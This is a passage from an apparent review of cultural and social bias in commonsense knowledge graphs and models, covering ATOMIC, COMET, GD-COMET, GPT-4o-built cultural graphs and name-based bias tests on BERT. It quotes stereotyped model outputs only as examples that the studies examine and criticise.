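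Hwang and colleagues paid 173 people about $15 an hour to rate triples from ATOMIC 2020 and three other graphs. To qualify, workers took a test of six hand-picked triples and had to give acceptable answers to all six, or to five and give a good written reason for their answer to the sixth. The test keeps out careless workers, but it also favours people who share the researchers' sense of what is likely. Raters could skip a triple if its concepts were too unfamiliar, yet only 1.5% of the ATOMIC triples ended up without a judgment. That would be expected if writers and raters had similar backgrounds, but it could also be because many of ATOMIC's events are familiar almost anywhere.

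### The same questions in India and the United States

Acharya and colleagues asked people in India and the United States about six rituals that most cultures have: births, birthdays, comings of age, weddings, funerals and New Year. Participants described how long a ritual lasts, how many people attend and who matters most. For each important person, they then answered questions adapted from ATOMIC, such as what the person needs to do beforehand and how the person feels afterwards. The researchers collected 38 responses from India and 39 from the United States.

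| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a wedding | a few hours | several days |
| Wedding guests | fewer than 100 | several hundred |
| Before the wedding, the bride | plans the event and her dress | may have to get to know the groom's family, or even the groom |
| Most important at a wedding after the couple | the bride's mother | the groom's mother |
| Most important at a birth | mother, father, doctor | father, mother, family |
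| Length of a funeral | a few hours | 13 days |

Each country supplied only about six responses per ritual, too few to estimate what most people in either country think. Tamil was the most common native language after English, which suggests that the Indian answers over-represent one part of the country.

The largest differences concern length and number of guests, and ATOMIC has no relation for either, but the entry about the bride would fit under xNeed. A graph built by workers in one country would probably contain only one of the two answers. It is unknown how much of ATOMIC would change in this way. Acharya and colleagues picked rituals because they expected these to vary, and they expect no such variation for events like reading a book or breaking a window.

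### A COMET trained on more cultures

The standard COMET takes the event "PersonX eats a dutch baby" literally, although a Dutch baby is a kind of pancake. Bhatia and Shwartz built GD-COMET (for "geo-diverse") to fix such errors without collecting a new ATOMIC in every country.

They started from BART, the language model behind the ATOMIC 2020 version of COMET, and trained it in two stages. The first stage used 770,000 statements from CANDLE, a collection of facts about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions in 386 cultures that a program extracted from English web pages. (It is unrelated to the 2024 system of the same name.) In the second stage, they trained the model on ATOMIC 2020 as usual.

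Ten graduate students, two each from India, South Korea, Nigeria, Iran and Indonesia, rated both models' inferences about their own culture from 0 to 3. GD-COMET raised the score for cultural relevance from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea. It clearly improved the score for avoiding stereotypes for India (2.16 to 2.54) but hardly changed it for South Korea (1.86 to 1.92).

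Bhatia and Shwartz also gave the inferences to a system that answers multiple-choice questions about film and television stills. The system had been trained only on Western, mostly North American films. The table shows its accuracy on test images from four regions.

| Region | No added knowledge | With COMET | With GD-COMET | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 65.3% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 91.2% |
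| South Asia | 64.9% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 93.0% |
| Africa | 58.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| East Asia | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.1% | 83.1% |

COMET's inferences slightly improved accuracy on Western and East Asian images and slightly reduced it on the others. GD-COMET's inferences improved accuracy for every region, most of all on African images. In one case, GD-COMET linked bowing in South Korea with an apology, and only the system using it chose the right answer. But GD-COMET also improved accuracy on Western images by three points over COMET, so some of the gain is general. The accuracy gap between Western and East Asian images stayed at about 17 points, twice the gap for people.

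If-then training was still necessary. A version trained on CANDLE's facts but not ATOMIC 2020 scored 52.7% overall, below the system with no added knowledge (58.6%). This also limits the remedy, because the model can learn from CANDLE that a custom exists but learns what people want and feel mainly from ATOMIC 2020's workers. Bhatia and Shwartz acknowledge that knowing a custom exists is not the same as knowing how people in that culture see it.

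### Cultural knowledge from a language model

Another approach is to have a language model write the inferences for each country. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, did this with GPT-4o for China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They used five relations and 65 subjects from daily life, such as breakfast, wedding gifts and mourning clothes. Three of the relations (xNeed, xEffect and oEffect) came from ATOMIC, and two new ones cover what X or others will probably want to do next.

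GPT-4o first wrote if-then statements for each subject. It then broke some of them into smaller steps and added what would happen afterwards, and the team repeated this expansion three times. This produced chains of statements, which ATOMIC mostly lacks. The team built each country's graph in English and, except for England, again in the national language. In all, they kept 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other four languages.

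Two people from each country judged a sample. They had lived there for at least ten years, and both of their parents were from there. They marked whether each statement was correct, whether it was specific to their country, and whether each chain made sense.

| Country | Language of the graph | Specific to the country | Correct | Chain makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
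| China | English | 80.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
| China | Chinese | 59.1% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Egypt | English | 56.9% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 13.4% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Japan | English | 72.7% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Japan | Japanese | 55.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia | English | 40.0% | 81.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 42.1% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o usually did better in English, even when writing about countries where English is not the main language. The weakest result was the Arabic graph, where most statements were correct but raters found only 13.4% specific to Egypt. GPT-4o was mostly writing things that are true anywhere. Indonesian had the lowest share of correct statements. Tonga and colleagues think GPT-4o had too little training text in these languages.

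Comparisons between countries are less reliable because each country had a different pair of raters, and some pairs may have been stricter than others. All ten raters had university degrees, so the checks reflect the views of educated people. A low specificity score is not always a fault. England's 40% may only mean that many English habits are common elsewhere.

The weaker graphs still had some use. Tonga and colleagues added five relevant statements to the prompts of 12 small models that were answering questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Statements in the local language raised average accuracy by 1.0 point on the Indonesian test and 0.4 on the Arab one. English statements raised it by 0.8 on the Indonesian test and lowered it by 0.7 on the Arab one. Some models changed much more than the average. On the Arab test, Arabic statements raised one Qwen model from 49.3% to 59.6% and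 lowered one Gemma model from 57.3% to 42.9%.

Models that write about cultures can produce stereotypes. For every country except England, raters checked 30 statements about weddings and death in each language. They found no stereotypes in the statements about China, but judged 20% of those written in Japanese to be stereotyped or overgeneralized.

### Stereotypes about groups

ATOMIC's xAttr relation records how others would describe PersonX. The placeholder gives no information about the person, so workers can judge only from the event. COMET, however, accepts any text as an event, including "a Cuban person is running", and will then describe a person whose nationality is in the input.

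Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, tested this with COMET trained on ATOMIC and two models trained on other inference data. They put 71 labels for social groups into everyday situations, such as holding a cup or going for a walk, and collected COMET's inferences for xAttr, xWant and xEffect. In the paper's supplement, a Protestant who is running "is seen as stubborn" and a Cuban who is running "is seen as greedy". Both are worded like answers to xAttr, though running doesn't suggest either trait.

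The researchers themselves judged 1,281 of the three models' inferences. Labels for social class and politics produced stereotypes most often, although most earlier work had looked at race and gender. Inferences about poor, working-class and formerly incarcerated people were especially negative.

The four judges, one Russian, one Chinese and two white Americans, often disagreed about what counts as a stereotype. Given that a Cuban person needs help, a model inferred that the person gets a job. One judge read this as a negative stereotype about Cubans and work, and another saw no stereotype. The judges seemed to disagree most about less familiar stereotypes and about groups that Americans do not usually stereotype.

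Harmful statements can also come directly from a graph. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched ConceptNet and GenericsKB for 329 words for professions, religions, nationalities and genders. Automatic classifiers marked about 4% of the relevant triples in ConceptNet and over a third of the sentences in GenericsKB as having a positive or negative slant. One ConceptNet triple links "lawyer" with "dishonest". These counts are rough, since people who checked the ConceptNet statements marked as negative agreed with one classifier 34% of the time and with the other 53%.

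Mehrabi and colleagues tested a COMET model trained on ConceptNet, and its output included the claim that "muslim" causes terrorism. They did not audit ATOMIC, but they also tested a story generator trained on both ConceptNet and ATOMIC. For some religions, up to 60% of its output was negative, though they could not tell from this test which graph was responsible, if either was.

As a remedy, they removed every slanted triple, positive or negative, before training COMET. People then rated 60.5% of its output as neutral, up from 55.8%, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. The filter probably removed many harmless facts along with the prejudiced ones.

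Hwang and colleagues used people instead of classifiers to remove prejudiced entries from ConceptNet's triples. The workers screened three relations, which cover what someone can do, what they are like and what motivates them. They did not screen ATOMIC 2020's 148,194 xAttr triples, most of which came straight from ATOMIC. Screening also works only when workers recognize a prejudice, and the disagreements among Sotnikova and colleagues suggest that workers will miss some.

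### Changing only the name

A person's name in a SocialIQA question should almost never affect the right answer, so *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) looked for bias in BERT, fine-tuned on SocialIQA, by changing the names. It took 50 contexts with the question "How would you describe [name]?" and inserted 220 names, each associated with a gender and one of four American racial or ethnic groups. A language model created the wrong answers by replacing up to three words in the right one. This gave 19.2 million questions.

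For each name, the team calculated how often distractors containing a given word fooled BERT. For Nichelle, 183 of the 5,457 distractors containing "violent" did so, or 3.4%, according to An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, a follow-up study. The researchers then compared the average success rates of a word, $s_A$ and $s_B$, for two groups of names:

$$RD = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_A + s_B)}$$

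"Violent" had a value of 0.039 when Black women's names were compared with white women's names. If the average success rate is 3.4%, that means about 3.47% with Black women's names and 3.33% with white women's. The gap is tiny but very unlikely to be due to chance. "Dead" and "innocent" also worked better with Black women's names, while "outgoing", "funny" and "loud" worked better with white women's. The contrast was starker in a single context, where "vicious" and "brutal" worked better with Black women's names and "educated" and "caring" worked better with white women's.

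An and colleagues compared these patterns with a survey in which Americans described how their society sees different groups. BERT's associations with Black and white women matched white respondents' answers better than Black respondents'.

The follow-up study examined why BERT treats names differently. BERT splits uncommon words into several tokens but keeps common ones, such as "Nancy", as a single token. In American voter records, white and male names are more likely than others to be a single token, so what looks like racial bias could be a side effect of how the model splits rare names.

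To separate the two explanations, An and Rudinger chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens. They recorded which words led BERT to wrong answers for each name, then tested whether that pattern alone was enough to predict which of two groups the name belonged to. For a fair model, this test would be right about half the time.

The classifier was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. It separated Black and white women's names perfectly even when every name was a single token, so race matters apart from token length. It could also distinguish Black women's one-token names from their three-token names, so token length matters apart from race. Giving all names the same number of tokens would therefore leave the racial difference in place, and removing the racial difference would still leave rarer names, which more often belong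 to minorities, at a disadvantage. The results were similar but weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split words differently.

Neither study found a good remedy. An and colleagues tried four published methods for reducing bias. One, which removes information about race from the model's internal representations, left Black and white women's names as easy to tell apart as before. An and Rudinger made 16 extra copies of SocialIQA's training questions with names spread evenly across the groups, then fine-tuned BERT on them. This hardly helped, which suggests that most of the bias came from pretraining, not from SocialIQA. The models in these studies are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

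### Can one gold answer be right everywhere?

Researchers disagree about whether common sense is shared widely enough for a question to have a single gold answer. Acharya and colleagues object to treating it as "a universal monolith", and Bhatia and Shwartz also reject the idea that it applies everywhere, but An and Rudinger describe the people in SocialIQA's questions as "completely generic and interchangeable". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the country where something happens may be a good reason to change an answer even though a person's name is not. SocialIQA's contexts rarely mention the country.

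If a question asked what a bride needs to do before her wedding, and the options included "choose a dress" and "get to know the groom's family", an American and an Indian could reasonably choose differently. ATOMIC could list both answers, though it would not show who gave which. SocialIQA allows only one correct answer, and a majority vote favours whichever group has more workers. Sap and colleagues mention in a footnote that culture can influence theory of mind, but their method cannot record such differences.

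One solution is to attach a country to each answer, as Acharya and colleagues do in their graph. Another is to write a separate test for each place. The Indonesian test that Tonga and colleagues used covers 11 provinces, which suggests that even a country may be too large a unit.

The case for keeping a single answer is that most of SocialIQA is about ordinary mishaps and favours, and people nearly everywhere would probably mop up spilled food and feel grateful for help. Having people in several countries answer the same questions would test this, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The plausibility ratings that Palta and colleagues collected can't settle it, because all their raters lived in the United States.
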